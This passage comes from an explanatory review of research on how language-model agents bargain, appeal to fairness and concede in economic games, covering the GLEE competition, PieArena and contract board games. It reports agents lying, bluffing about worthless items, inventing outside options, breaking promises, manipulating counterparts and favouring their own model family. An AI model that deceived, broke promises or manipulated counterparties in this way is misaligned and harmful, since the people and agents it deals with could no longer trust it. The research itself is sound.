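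Models that spoke kindly didn't reliably make concessions. Claude comforted its subordinates most often but was the least willing to share computing capacity, while GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern. The comparison isn't exact, because Claude may have had more time to reason than the others in the capacity test. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a model will concede because it sounds sympathetic.

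One variant comes close to a controlled test of emotional wording. Claude had just enough time to finish its own task and had to choose between continuing and replying to a message from a peer working on a proof. Cassel and colleagues wrote five versions of the message, with increasing distress, and recorded 150 decisions for each. Claude replied at most twice to each of the three calmest versions. It replied 142 times when the peer said it had been stuck for hours and was getting frustrated, and all 150 times when the peer was exhausted and demoralised.

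The jump may also be a response to a greater need for help. The moderately distressed peer ended by saying that it was "regrouping now", which suggests that it had a plan, whereas the more distressed ones doubted that they could finish. Claude's behavior also depended on what it had to give up to help. As a monitor, it always intervened against abuse when this left at most one other conversation unchecked, but only 18% of the time when it left 200 unchecked.

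Claude and Gemini treated models of their own family better on average, and Grok treated other Grok models worse. But Grok agents often asked for less, which may explain part of their poor treatment. Claude's favouritism was close to zero in the two settings with a distressed agent, but clear when another agent asked for money from the budget. To find out why, the researchers gave some agents false names. Claude gave money to 55.0% of agents labelled as Claude and 20.6% of those labelled as GPT-5.5, and the real identity of the model asking made almost no difference.

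Some agents appealed to their shared identity, a norm-based argument that only copies of the same model can make. It didn't always work. In one session over a pool of computing capacity, a Claude agent argued that both sides were the same model and so should make the best use of the pool together. The other Claude refused, and in its private reasoning called this "exactly the kind of superficially cooperative argument that erodes role boundaries".

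## Fairness and other moral framings in the GLEE competition

The requesters in Sadab and colleagues' tournament mostly appealed to need. Hayden Arnold of KAIST, a South Korean university, built an agent that could choose among five kinds of moral appeal, including fairness. He entered it in the GLEE competition and compared how often each kind succeeded across about 21,500 messages.

The competition uses GLEE (Games in Language-based Economic Environments), a platform with three kinds of game (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024). In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which loses value for each of them with every round of delay. In negotiation, a seller and a buyer take turns naming a price, and there is no penalty for delay. In persuasion, a seller offers 20 items, one per round, at a fixed price. The seller knows whether each item is good or worthless,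 but the buyer finds out only after the round. Only some versions allow free-text messages.

In about 80,000 games between models from 2024 and 2025, allowing messages made little difference to how evenly players divided money. It raised a fairness score by one to two points, on a scale where an even split scores 100 and a 60–40 split scores 96. In persuasion games, the share of good items that buyers bought was 9 to 19 percentage points lower when sellers wrote free text than when sellers could only recommend buying or not.

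The GLEE Competition ran in August 2026, with agents playing live against other agents and humans. An agent's score depended on how its payoff ranked among those of others who played the same role in the same version of a game. Arnold's agent finished 55th of 198 teams.

### An agent that learns which framing works

In *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, Arnold (2026) describes an agent that separated decisions from language. A solver based on economic theory chose every price, division and recommendation. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, then wrote a message of about 300 characters to go with each move. It was prompted to play hardball and to attack the opponent's position but "never who they are". This instruction ruled out criticism of the opponent's character, but not accusations of unfairness.

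The five framings (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) come from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people base moral judgements on. When an opponent in one bargaining game called its own proposal fair, Arnold's agent accused it of unfairness in the language of purity. The agent replied that calling a 70% share fair "undermines the integrity of this negotiation" and proposed an "honest, clean deal". When another opponent offered "a fair split", the agent cited a "proven negotiation protocol" to support its own figure of $373,582, which had come from the solver.

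The agent chose framings using Thompson sampling, a method for learning which of several options works best while still trying the others. It kept a probability distribution over each framing's success rate. Before each message, it drew a random number from each distribution and used the framing with the highest draw. It then updated that framing's distribution according to the result.

Suppose that loyalty has succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and fairness in 1 of 2. If the agent started by treating every success rate as equally likely, its estimates are now 58% and 50%. Fairness has been tried fewer times, so its distribution is wider, and it produces the higher of the two draws 38% of the time. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the agent settles on whatever has worked. When the opponent's identity was available, which happened in about half of the games, the agent also saved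 what it had learned for their next meeting.

### Moral framing and sales

The solver sometimes bluffed by recommending worthless items. Suppose half of the items are good, the price is 100, and a good item is worth 150 to the buyer. If the seller recommends every good item and half of the worthless ones, two thirds of the recommended items are good. Recommended items are worth 100 on average, so a buyer who follows the recommendations breaks even. Arnold's agent normally bluffed at 70% of this break-even rate. It never bluffed in the first three rounds, and it stopped bluffing after three refusals in a row.

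The table shows how often buyers purchased the item after each kind of message.

| Framing | Messages | Purchases: all messages | Advised against buying | Purchases: sales pitches | Purchases: pitches for worthless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 2,667 | 65.8% | 6.3% | 68.4% | 73.5% |
| Fairness | 2,115 | 56.1% | 16.9% | 63.9% | 74.1% |
| Purity | 2,119 | 57.3% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
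| Authority | 311 | 49.2% | 7.4% | 52.1% | 70.5% |
| Care | 2,125 | 30.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 59.6% |

The analysis makes appeals to care look far less effective than they were, because it counted a message as a failure if it honestly advised the buyer not to buy and the buyer took that advice. Half of the care messages gave such advice. Among sales pitches alone, the gap in success rate between loyalty and care shrinks from about 35 percentage points to 19. Fairness pitches did almost as well as loyalty pitches, and slightly better when the item was worthless.

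Arnold labelled messages by counting words from a list for each framing. Most of the words that marked a message as care were "protect", "safe", "secure" and "risk". Without such words, only 14 of the 2,125 messages would still count as care. The care figures therefore mostly measure warnings and reassurance, and provide almost no evidence about appeals to compassion or guilt.

A harder problem is that the agent chose its framings according to earlier results. It has reason to keep the same framing while a buyer keeps buying, and it tries others when a buyer refuses. Difficult buyers can therefore lower the average success rates of those other framings. Suppose one buyer purchases 80% of items and another 20%, whatever the seller writes. The agent sends the first buyer 20 loyalty messages and the second 4 messages with each framing, including loyalty. Loyalty's expected success rate is then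 70%, and every other framing's is 20%.

The pitches for worthless items suggest that something like this happened. With every framing, these pitches succeeded more often than pitches in general, probably because the agent stopped bluffing when a buyer kept refusing, so its bluffs went mostly to buyers who were already buying. When Arnold adjusted for the item's quality and the round, the ranking of the framings barely changed, but these adjustments don't account for how trusting each buyer was. Arnold says a randomized trial would be needed to show causation. Sadab and colleagues used random assignment to compare pleas for one person with pleas for a group, and found no clear difference.

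Another team in the competition, Galat and Rizoiu (2026), randomized its wording, though not its moral framing. In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, their sellers used a standard template, messages that were more rhetorical, or a bare "Yes." or "No." Sellers using the bare messages sold as much as those using the template. Those using the rhetorical messages sold 4.4 percentage points less, a difference that could be due to chance, but the margin of error nearly rules out a benefit. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

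The sellers' choice of which items to recommend mattered much more. Recommending every item, rather than only the good ones, raised sales by 19.4 points in games where buyers could expect to profit by buying everything, and lowered them by 6.7 points in games where they could not. This makes it less likely that the gaps in Arnold's table come mainly from the wording.

### Moral framing and offers

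In the other two games, a message came with an offer that the opponent could judge for itself, and the framing hardly mattered.

| Framing | Bargaining offers accepted | Negotiation offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 18.1% | 3.6% |
| Fairness | 16.9% | 4.2% |
| Care | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| Purity | 14.8% | 5.1% |
| Authority | 12.4% | 2.8% |

Arnold measured the strength of the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). V was 0.26 in persuasion, 0.05 in bargaining and 0.035 in negotiation. For a yes-or-no outcome, the square of V is the share of the variance that the framing accounts for, so these values correspond to about 7%, 0.2% and 0.1%. The bargaining result is statistically significant (p = 0.025), but with 4,661 messages even a tiny association can be significant. The negotiation result is not significant (p = 0.059).

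These rates aren't adjusted for how generous the offers were. If the agent made slightly better offers when it talked about loyalty, that alone could explain the six-point spread. The analysis also has no category for offers without moral language, so it can't show whether appealing to fairness worked better than making the offer in neutral words or with no message.

We would also expect a weak association if many opponents ignored the messages. Arnold's results combine humans with AI agents of all kinds, and some agents in the competition decided their moves without a language model. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) describes the winning agent, whose final version made each decision locally within a millisecond. Arnold's own agent might have reworded its reply after a fairness appeal in bargaining, but it would not have changed its offer,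 because its solver estimated the opponent's patience from the offers.

Overt pressure also seems to have been uncommon. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, used fixed rules to classify opponents in 298,357 games from the competition. They labelled the opponent as coercive in 3.3% of bargaining games, 5.3% of negotiations and 7.9% of persuasion games, but as hardline in 44.6% of negotiations. No independent human coders checked the labels, and the scheme has no category for appeals to fairness.

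### When an even split costs the listener something

Whether agreeing to an even split is a concession depends on what the listener could get by refusing. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked this out for two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum, with no deadline. Each player has a discount factor, the fraction of its value that money keeps after one round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now.

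Suppose that one player, "me", keeps a share *x* whenever it proposes, and the opponent keeps a share *y* whenever it proposes. If the opponent refuses an offer, it can propose in the next round and keep *y*, which is worth *d*_opp × *y* now. The first player must offer at least that much, so *x* = 1 − *d*_opp × *y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − *d*_me × *x*. Solving the two equations gives the proposer's share:

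*x* = (1 − *d*_opp) / (1 − *d*_me × *d*_opp)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the proposer's share is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If the proposer's factor is 0.95 and the opponent's is 0.8, the share rises to 0.2/0.24, or about 83%, because the more patient player loses less by waiting.

Suppose the opponent proposes an even split and calls it fair. If the listener refuses, it can make the next proposal, but it has to wait a round.

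| Listener's factor | Speaker's factor | Listener's share if it proposes next | Value of that share now | Gain or loss from accepting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6% | 47.4% | +2.6 points |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 83.3% | 79.2% | −29.2 points |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 20.8% | 16.7% | +33.3 points |

A patient listener therefore loses a lot by accepting an equal-split appeal from an impatient speaker. When both are equally patient, the listener should accept half even if it cares only about money. Refusing half pays only if the listener's discount factor is greater than 1/(2 − *d*), where *d* is the speaker's discount factor. Shapira and colleagues used factors of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. With these values, refusing half pays whenever the listener is the more patient player. So a model that accepts an even split wasn't necessarily persuaded by talk of fairness.

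Shapira and colleagues print a game in which Alice and Bob have ten rounds to divide $1,000. The money keeps its full value for Alice but loses 10% per round for Bob. Alice first demands $900, with the message "Let's start fair." Bob refuses and proposes $500 each, calling it "the fairest way to start", and Alice accepts.

Without a deadline, Rubinstein's formula would give Alice the whole sum, because she loses nothing by waiting. But in this game Bob would make the final offer, in round ten, and could keep everything. In round nine, Alice would therefore have to offer him $900 and could keep only $100. By the same reasoning, she could keep $190 in round seven, $271 in round five and about $344 in round three, so Bob needed to offer her only about $344 in round two. By accepting his even split, she got about $156 more than she could expect from a purely self-interested opponent.

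The formula also assumes that the other side will accept the theoretical division. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aglan, 2026) estimates the smallest share that opponents in the competition would accept from the paper's rule-based agent. In one common setting, where that agent's discount factor was 0.95, the typical threshold was 28% for AI opponents with a factor of 0.8 and about 51% for the most patient opponents, who had a factor of 1. Rubinstein's formula implies 17% and 100%, though the comparison is rough because these games had a known deadline.

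Exact equality also seemed to have an appeal of its own. In games with hidden discount factors and no known deadline, opponents accepted 83% of opening offers that gave them exactly half, compared with 61% of those that gave them 48%. The two-point difference in share hardly explains the 22-point difference in acceptance. The opponents may have valued equality, or their programmers may have set half as the minimum. In either case, offering exactly half can make acceptance more likely without any mention of fairness.

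But always opening with an even split was a poor strategy. One copy of Srivastava and Aglan's agent that did this, and also accepted low early offers more readily, scored about 2.4 percentile points below two unmodified copies running at the same time. In simulated replays of past games, a version that always split evenly lost much more. A version that relied on bargaining theory alone did even worse, because it often failed to reach a deal. A patient player who refuses an even split because theory predicts a larger share may therefore end up with less.

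### Alignment training and stated norms

Training may be one reason models favour even splits. A base model learns to predict text, much of it written by people. Developers then usually give it alignment training to make it produce responses people approve of. If people approve of fair and cooperative answers, this training might push models toward the norms people endorse and away from how people actually behave.

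Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested a version of this idea with 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its aligned counterpart. They gave both models the record of a game up to the point where a human had to make a choice, such as accepting or rejecting an offer, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the options with what the human did. The 10,050 human decisions came from GLEE's three games and from repeated games of cooperation and coordination.

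| Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| GLEE bargaining | 75 pairs | 4 pairs |
| GLEE persuasion | 32 pairs | 4 pairs |
| GLEE negotiation | 25 pairs | 1 pair |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 pairs | 13 pairs |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 pairs | 57 pairs |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 pairs | 62 pairs |

Base models were better at predicting repeated interactions, while aligned models were better at predicting single decisions. The same reversal occurred within GLEE's bargaining games, where aligned models predicted the first round better in 61 pairs and worse in 32, but by the second round base models were better in 82 pairs and worse in 4. The counts leave out pairs in which neither model predicted well or in which either model often failed to choose one of the listed options.

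The researchers conclude that alignment training creates a *normative bias*. In their view, aligned models predict that people will follow norms, and fail to predict the bluffing and retaliation that develop as a game goes on. The reversal is evidence against the simpler explanation that alignment training makes models worse at prediction in general.

However, "normative" here can mean either the fair and cooperative behaviour that people approve of or the choice that game theory prescribes. In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Equilibrium play isn't always fair or cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player betrays the other. The lotteries involve no other player, so the aligned models' advantage there can't come from expecting people to be fair.

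The study also doesn't show the direction of the errors in bargaining. Evidence that aligned models overestimate how often people accept even splits or reject uneven ones would support the fairness hypothesis. But the main measure is a correlation between predictions and choices, which can be low for other reasons. For instance, alignment training might make a model worse at using the history of a game, which would also explain why its disadvantage appears only after the first round. Telling the models to adopt a selfish persona didn't remove the gap, and base models still predicted better in 100 of 106 comparisons across bargaining and negotiation.

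The results therefore fit the idea that alignment training pushes models toward stated norms, but they are weak evidence that this explains fairness in bargaining, partly because predicting what a human will do is a different task from deciding what to do oneself. A more direct test would give base and aligned versions of the same model identical offers, with and without an appeal to fairness, and compare how much each concedes.

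## Bargaining styles of the main model families

Developers train their models differently, so Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models could differ in how often they appeal to fairness and how readily they concede. Studies from 2025 and 2026 contain much evidence on which models get good terms, but very little on which make norm-based appeals. None of them appears to count equal-split appeals, accusations of unfairness, guilt appeals and moral criticism separately for each family and report what the models gained from each kind.

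### Counts of appeals by model

The most direct count comes from *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), in which six models played a board game, mostly against copies of themselves. Two players cross a four-by-four board, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. Players get 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for every chip left over, but nothing if they don't reach it.

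On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can reach their goals without trading. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, only one player can reach their goal without trading, which gives that player a much stronger bargaining position.

Before anyone moves, the players have up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. In one version, they agree on how many points each will give the other on reaching the goal. In two others, they agree on which squares each will pay for on the other's behalf. To discourage generosity, the prompt told each model it was "a selfish agent who only cares about your own score".

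GPT-5 mini then labelled the negotiations for ten tactics. One was an appeal to fairness, which covers any use of balance, equal splits or fairness to justify a position. GPT-5 mini found this tactic in 74% of Claude Haiku 4.5's contracts, compared with 39% for the other five models (GPT-4.1, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models). The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

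A separate label, for guilt or social pressure, covers language that implies selfishness, unfairness, blame or moral criticism, so a count of it doesn't show how often each occurs. Wyse and colleagues don't say that any model is especially prone to such language, but their printed example is from Haiku. One copy had proposed payments of 5 and 15 points. The other replied that this was a test of whether it would "accept an unfair deal", and called an earlier claim "intellectually dishonest". The accusation of unfairness had some basis, because on that type of board each player needs the same number of chips from the other.

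The experiment included only one Anthropic model, Haiku, one OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, and none from Google or xAI, so the result is about individual models rather than families. It may not hold even for Haiku in other games. In small runs of the resource game in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Haiku used fairness words less often than GPT-5.4 mini. Either the board game leads Haiku to talk more about fairness, or GPT-5 mini's labels and a keyword search detect different things.

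The examples also suggest that a model's arguments depend on its position. GPT-4.1 proposed payments of 10 points each as a "fair contract" when both players needed help. When it was the stronger player, it demanded 20 points and offered none, saying it didn't need anything from the other side, and got 18. Haiku often appealed to fairness, but it refused to negotiate on one unequal board because it had "no rational basis" for doing so. These examples were selected, but they resemble the law-case experiments in which students' idea of a fair award depended on which side they were on.

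*MAGPIE* (2025), which tests whether agents protect private information while they negotiate, reports figures by model for two broader behaviours in the condition with implicit instructions.

| Model | Manipulation | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.2% | 94.7% |

The first column is at best a rough guide to which models use norm-based appeals, because manipulation can include much more than that. Still, the table shows that applying pressure and making concessions are separate traits. GPT-4 did both in most cases, while Gemini usually compromised but manipulated much less often. Llama 4 Maverick scored close to zero on everything, apparently because it hardly took part. Yet it outperformed all the other models in Wyse and colleagues' board game when there was no contract, so a model that seems passive in one test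 may not be in another.

These counts also cannot be combined into one ranking. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) criticises earlier research for defining negotiation styles ad hoc, which makes tactics difficult to compare across studies. "Fairness" in that study of the board game, "manipulation" in *MAGPIE* and the fairness claim mismatch that Liang and Xu's judge looked for are three different things.

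### What the appeals earned

Wyse and colleagues measured payoffs in the version of the game where players promised each other points. A player's net points are what the other side promises to give it, minus what it promises in return. On boards where both players needed help, those who pressed a deadline netted 1.3 points on average. On unequal boards, stronger players who gave an ultimatum netted 7.4. The researchers discuss payoffs only for these two tactics, neither of which is a norm-based appeal.

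The gain from ultimatums may come more from the player's position than from the ultimatum itself. In a separate set of games between copies of GPT-4.1, the stronger player netted an average of 12.9 points when both sides could see each other's position, whatever tactics it used.

Self-play also makes net points a poor measure of how well fairness appeals work. One player's net gain is the other's net loss, so if both copies make the same appeal, their average is zero however persuasive it is. Suppose an appeal gains a player 4 points when only one side makes it and nothing when both do. If both sides make the appeal in six of ten negotiations and one side makes it in the other four, the sixteen players who made it gain 16 points in total. Their average is 1 point, a quarter of what the appeal gains when only one side makes it. The more often a model appeals to fairness, the more often both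 copies do so in the same negotiation, so this problem is worst for Haiku.

Haiku accepted 67% of contracts, compared with an average of 86% across models, so its frequent talk of fairness didn't go with a readiness to agree. Refusing contracts did Haiku little harm, because without any contract both copies still reached the goal in 82% of games, a rate that only Llama 4 Maverick exceeded.

Haiku and GPT-4.1 also played each other on the 20 boards where both needed help. Without a contract, players could promise to give each other chips for later steps, but nothing enforced these promises. Under the enforced contract, the software transferred the agreed chips automatically.

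| Arrangement | First to move | GPT-4.1's average score | Haiku 4.5's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | GPT-4.1 | 69.5 | 60.5 |
| No contract | Haiku 4.5 | 70.5 | 63.0 |
| Points contract | GPT-4.1 | 68.6 | 62.4 |
| Points contract | Haiku 4.5 | 69.3 | 58.2 |
| Enforced contract for squares | GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Enforced contract for squares | Haiku 4.5 | 59.0 | 60.8 |

Without a contract, two copies of Haiku averaged 70.0 points each, the highest score both players can reach together. Against GPT-4.1, Haiku scored 7 to 10 points less, while GPT-4.1 scored about 9 points more than it did against itself. One reason is that Haiku kept all 81 of the promises it was asked to honour in the games without a contract, while GPT-4.1 kept 81 of 109. Each broken promise saved the breaker a chip worth 5 points and could leave the other player short of chips.

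When the software enforced the agreement, the two models scored almost the same. Haiku, which invoked fairness most, was thus also more faithful to its agreements, and it lost points when GPT-4.1 was less faithful. These games don't show whether Haiku's appeals to fairness would have swayed GPT-4.1, because Wyse and colleagues report tactics only for the contract negotiations and don't break down payoffs by appeal for this pairing.

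### Bargaining against other developers' models

Yale University publicised a much larger tournament on 5 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes 15,000 negotiations among five leading models but does not name the models or the winner. This is almost certainly the tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), published in April, since the university, the number of negotiations and the number of models all match.

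Bergemann and colleagues summarise the results by style of play rather than by developer. The most successful model had the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate. When selling, it opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to reach a deal. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst as a buyer on both measures.

They attribute the winner's success to price discrimination, getting different prices from customers who value the same thing differently. Suppose a seller with a cost of 50 meets ten buyers who value the item at 60 and ten who value it at 100. A fixed price of 58 sells to all twenty for a profit of 160. A fixed price of 90 sells to ten for a profit of 400. A seller who starts high and comes down slowly might sell to the eager buyers at 90 and the others at 58, for a profit of 480. This works only if the eager buyers don't wait for the lower price. A buyer can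 do the same by starting low and raising its offer gradually, but a buyer who concedes at once can't find out which sellers would have taken less.

The reason quick concessions also lead to fewer deals is less obvious. Perhaps a buyer that has already offered its limit cannot go higher when the seller asks for one more concession.

An agent can hold out on price without being cold, so this result need not conflict with the MIT competition, where warmth helped agents and dominance lost them few deals. The Yale agents submitted binding offers separately from their messages, and the behavioural measures (opening demand, concession rate and patience) describe the offers. The tournament is therefore evidence that firm offers improve an agent's results, but not that any style of message does.

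*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), another Yale-led project, identifies the models it tested. It used negotiation exercises from business-school courses, such as a job offer, a price quotation and a licence for intellectual property. Each side knew only its own preferences and outside option. Thirteen models negotiated with each other in both roles, with up to six rounds of messages.

Zhu and colleagues ranked the models by estimating a skill score for each. A model's expected share of the surplus is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is its skill minus the opponent's, with adjustments for who speaks first and which role each side has. With equal skill and no adjustments, *d* is 0 and the share is 50%. A skill lead of 0.5 raises the share to about 62%, and a lead of 1 raises it to about 73%. Because the estimate uses the surplus shares, a narrow win counts for less than a large one.

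In the exercise that was only about price, where one side's gain is the other's loss, GPT-5 clearly led, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 lagged behind. In the exercises with several issues, the leading models were too close to separate, so Anthropic's models were not weak negotiators in general.

*PieArena* also profiles the models' deception, reputation, arithmetic and compliance with instructions. Lie rates were about 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's Grok models ranged from single digits to the low double digits. Sonnet lied nearly as often as GPT-5.2 and still did badly in the price exercise, so lying evidently didn't guarantee a good price. The rates are little evidence about most norm-based appeals, but they are relevant to guilt appeals, which often rest on a story about need that the listener can't check.

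*PieArena*'s ranking may also understate how much models in general differ in their willingness to yield. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept only those that passed several tests. One test required models to walk away reliably when no acceptable deal existed, which excluded those that would agree to anything.

Liang and Xu had the strongest GPT, Gemini and Qwen models in their study bargain with each other over supply contracts, with 480 negotiations for each pair. Every negotiation ended in a deal, so opponents walking away can't explain differences in surplus share.

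| Seller | Buyer | Seller's surplus share | Buyer's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini | GPT-5.2 | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen | Gemini | 21.0% | 79.0% |
| Gemini | Qwen | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| Qwen | GPT-5.2 | 33.6% | 66.4% |

Gemini did better than GPT-5.2 in both roles, taking 57.0% as the seller and 54.3% as the buyer. Against Qwen, Gemini took only 38.8% as the seller but 79.0% as the buyer, so Qwen was a much tougher buyer than GPT-5.2 and a much softer seller. Averaged over both roles, GPT-5.2 got 44% against Gemini and Qwen got 41%. Qwen's average is close to GPT-5.2's because its strong results as a buyer offset its weak results as a seller, and testing it only as a buyer would have made it look like a hard bargainer.

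In a University of Michigan study, models bargained by exchanging offers without arguments. The study analysed bargaining as a meta-game, in which the choice of model is itself a strategic move. Claude models gave their opponents the most and Gemini models the least. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often accepted less than its outside option when its opponent refused to concede, so a model can accept a bad deal without any appeal to fairness or other persuasion.

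Other results on Claude's generosity are mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 gave away more money than any other large model in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, and Sonnet 4.5 made equal splits somewhat more often than its rivals in the resource game. But Haiku 4.5 refused more contracts than any other model tested, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the least willing of five models to share computing capacity in Cassel and colleagues' tests. The evidence supports the claim that several Claude models conceded a lot in particular games, but no claim about how Claude responds to pressure.

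### Four models from one developer

If a model family has a bargaining style, its members should bargain alike. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models in the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept at least $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, so a price of $230,000 would split the surplus equally. Neither knew the other's limit. Each model negotiated against itself 100 times in free text, and the researchers repeated the experiment with numeric offers only. The paper's figures for people come from an earlier experiment with the same house.

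| Negotiator | Median price with messages | Seller's surplus share | Median price with numbers only | Leading tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 35% | $228,000 | Strong opening, gradual concessions |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | $226,000 | Building rapport |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 | Strong opening, gradual concessions |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 | Building rapport |
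| People | $230,000 | 50% | $230,000 | Active listening |

The four models did not all bargain the same way. GPT-4.1 nano opened strongly and then conceded gradually in half of its negotiations, and GPT-4o mini did so in about a third, while the other two relied on rapport. People most often listened and asked questions (30%), which every model did less than 5% of the time. Honesty also varied, with o4-mini inventing an outside option in 7% of cases and GPT-4.1 nano in 5%, compared with 3% for people.

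These tactics don't explain the prices. GPT-4o mini had the same leading tactic as GPT-4.1 nano, but they settled $3,500 apart, more than a third of the surplus. GPT-4o mini settled at the same price as GPT-4.1 mini, which had a different leading tactic. Removing the messages changed no median price by more than $500. The low prices more likely came from buyers opening at $225,000 and from several of the models revealing their own limit early when selling.

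These models also didn't default to an even split. Two of them gave the whole surplus to the buyer, while people settled in the middle. This is some evidence against the idea that language models generally favour equal divisions, though the models didn't know where the true midpoint was.

Changing the prompt shifted some prices more than changing the model did. Shah and colleagues added information about each side's time pressure and alternatives, in six combinations, with or without details of the house and comparable sales. Without those details, GPT-4.1 mini's median price was $225,000 in all six combinations. With them, it was between $230,000 and $233,800, a shift of at least half the surplus. The information about bargaining power hardly affected the model's median price, which was $232,500 whether the seller was strong or weak. With o4-mini, weak sellers got more than strong ones ($235,000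 versus $226,300).

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models aren't better at negotiating. But they tested only four small models from one company, which is a narrow basis for that conclusion, and *PieArena* suggests otherwise. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues had copies of each model negotiate a job offer with several issues, and measured how much of the largest possible joint gain they achieved. They also tested the models with a planning aid that tracks what the other side seems to want and sets goals for each round.

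| Negotiator | Share of possible joint gain | With planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Business students | 87.4% | not tested |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-4.1 was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 than to GPT-5. Google's models also differed widely, with Gemini 3 Pro doing significantly better than the students and Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly worse. A single figure for "GPT" or "Gemini" would therefore be misleading, although these scores measure only how well two copies of a model found a deal that suited both, not how they divided it.

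### Training, size and circumstances

Models from the same family seem to share a few traits. In Wyse and colleagues' game, both Llama models seldom argued that the other side depended on them more (17.5% of contracts, compared with 54% for the other models). Both also accepted more trades that brought them no benefit, despite the instruction to be selfish. The Qwen models tended to make lopsided deals. On unequal boards, 74% of their points contracts gave points to only one player, compared with 39% across all models. Each family had a larger and a smaller model in the experiment, so a shared trait is harder to attribute to size alone.

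Promise-keeping, by contrast, varied widely within both families. Without a contract, the larger Qwen model broke 39% of its promises and the smaller one 94%. The larger Llama model broke 13% and the smaller one 53%. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Haiku, Anthropic's small model, broke only 1%. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, since a player could run out of the chips it had promised.

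Training is the most plausible source of whatever families have in common, and experiments show that it can change bargaining greatly. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models to imitate examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled the models' surplus share but reduced their deal rate. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models according to the results of repeated play, which restored the deal rate but eroded the gains in surplus. The researchers attribute this conflict to a reward that gave the models no way to tell rejecting a bad deal from accepting one. A model trained this way learns to close deals, which an observer might mistake for an agreeable character.

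With a different reward, reinforcement learning can produce a hard bargainer. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that progressed in four phases from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion. It eventually earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 and a DeepSeek reasoning model. It also kept its advantage against hostile opponents, where general-purpose models often collapsed. Developers can therefore train for resistance to hostility, which is not a fixed property of a model family.

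Neither experiment shows that training caused the differences between models such as Claude and GPT, because commercial models differ in data, size and alignment training all at once. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that models accept losing deals because their original training rewarded agreeableness, but this is a hypothesis about all the models rather than about the differences between them.

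Circumstances can matter as much as the model does. With the same prompt and board, GPT-4.1's stronger players netted 12.9 points when each side could see the other's position, but only 5.1 when neither could. When both players needed help, copies of GPT-4.1 agreed on equal coverage of squares in 70% of cases with full information and 95% without it. That difference isn't statistically significant, but it fits the explanation that equal splits are a safe guess under uncertainty.

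The same models can also look egalitarian or ruthless depending on what they are dividing. Contracts over squares gave each player the same number in 49% of unequal games, even though one player had little need of the other. Contracts over points on the same boards were often extremely unequal. Points are easy to compare, but the value of a square depends on the route, so a model that can't work out what its advantage is worth may settle for an equal number of squares.

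Yet Anthropic found in its book-trading experiment that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is compatible with the large effects of prompts in the other studies, because telling an agent to be tough is a smaller change than giving it market data, a view of its opponent's position or a planning aid, all of which it can use to work out a better offer.

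### How quickly profiles go out of date

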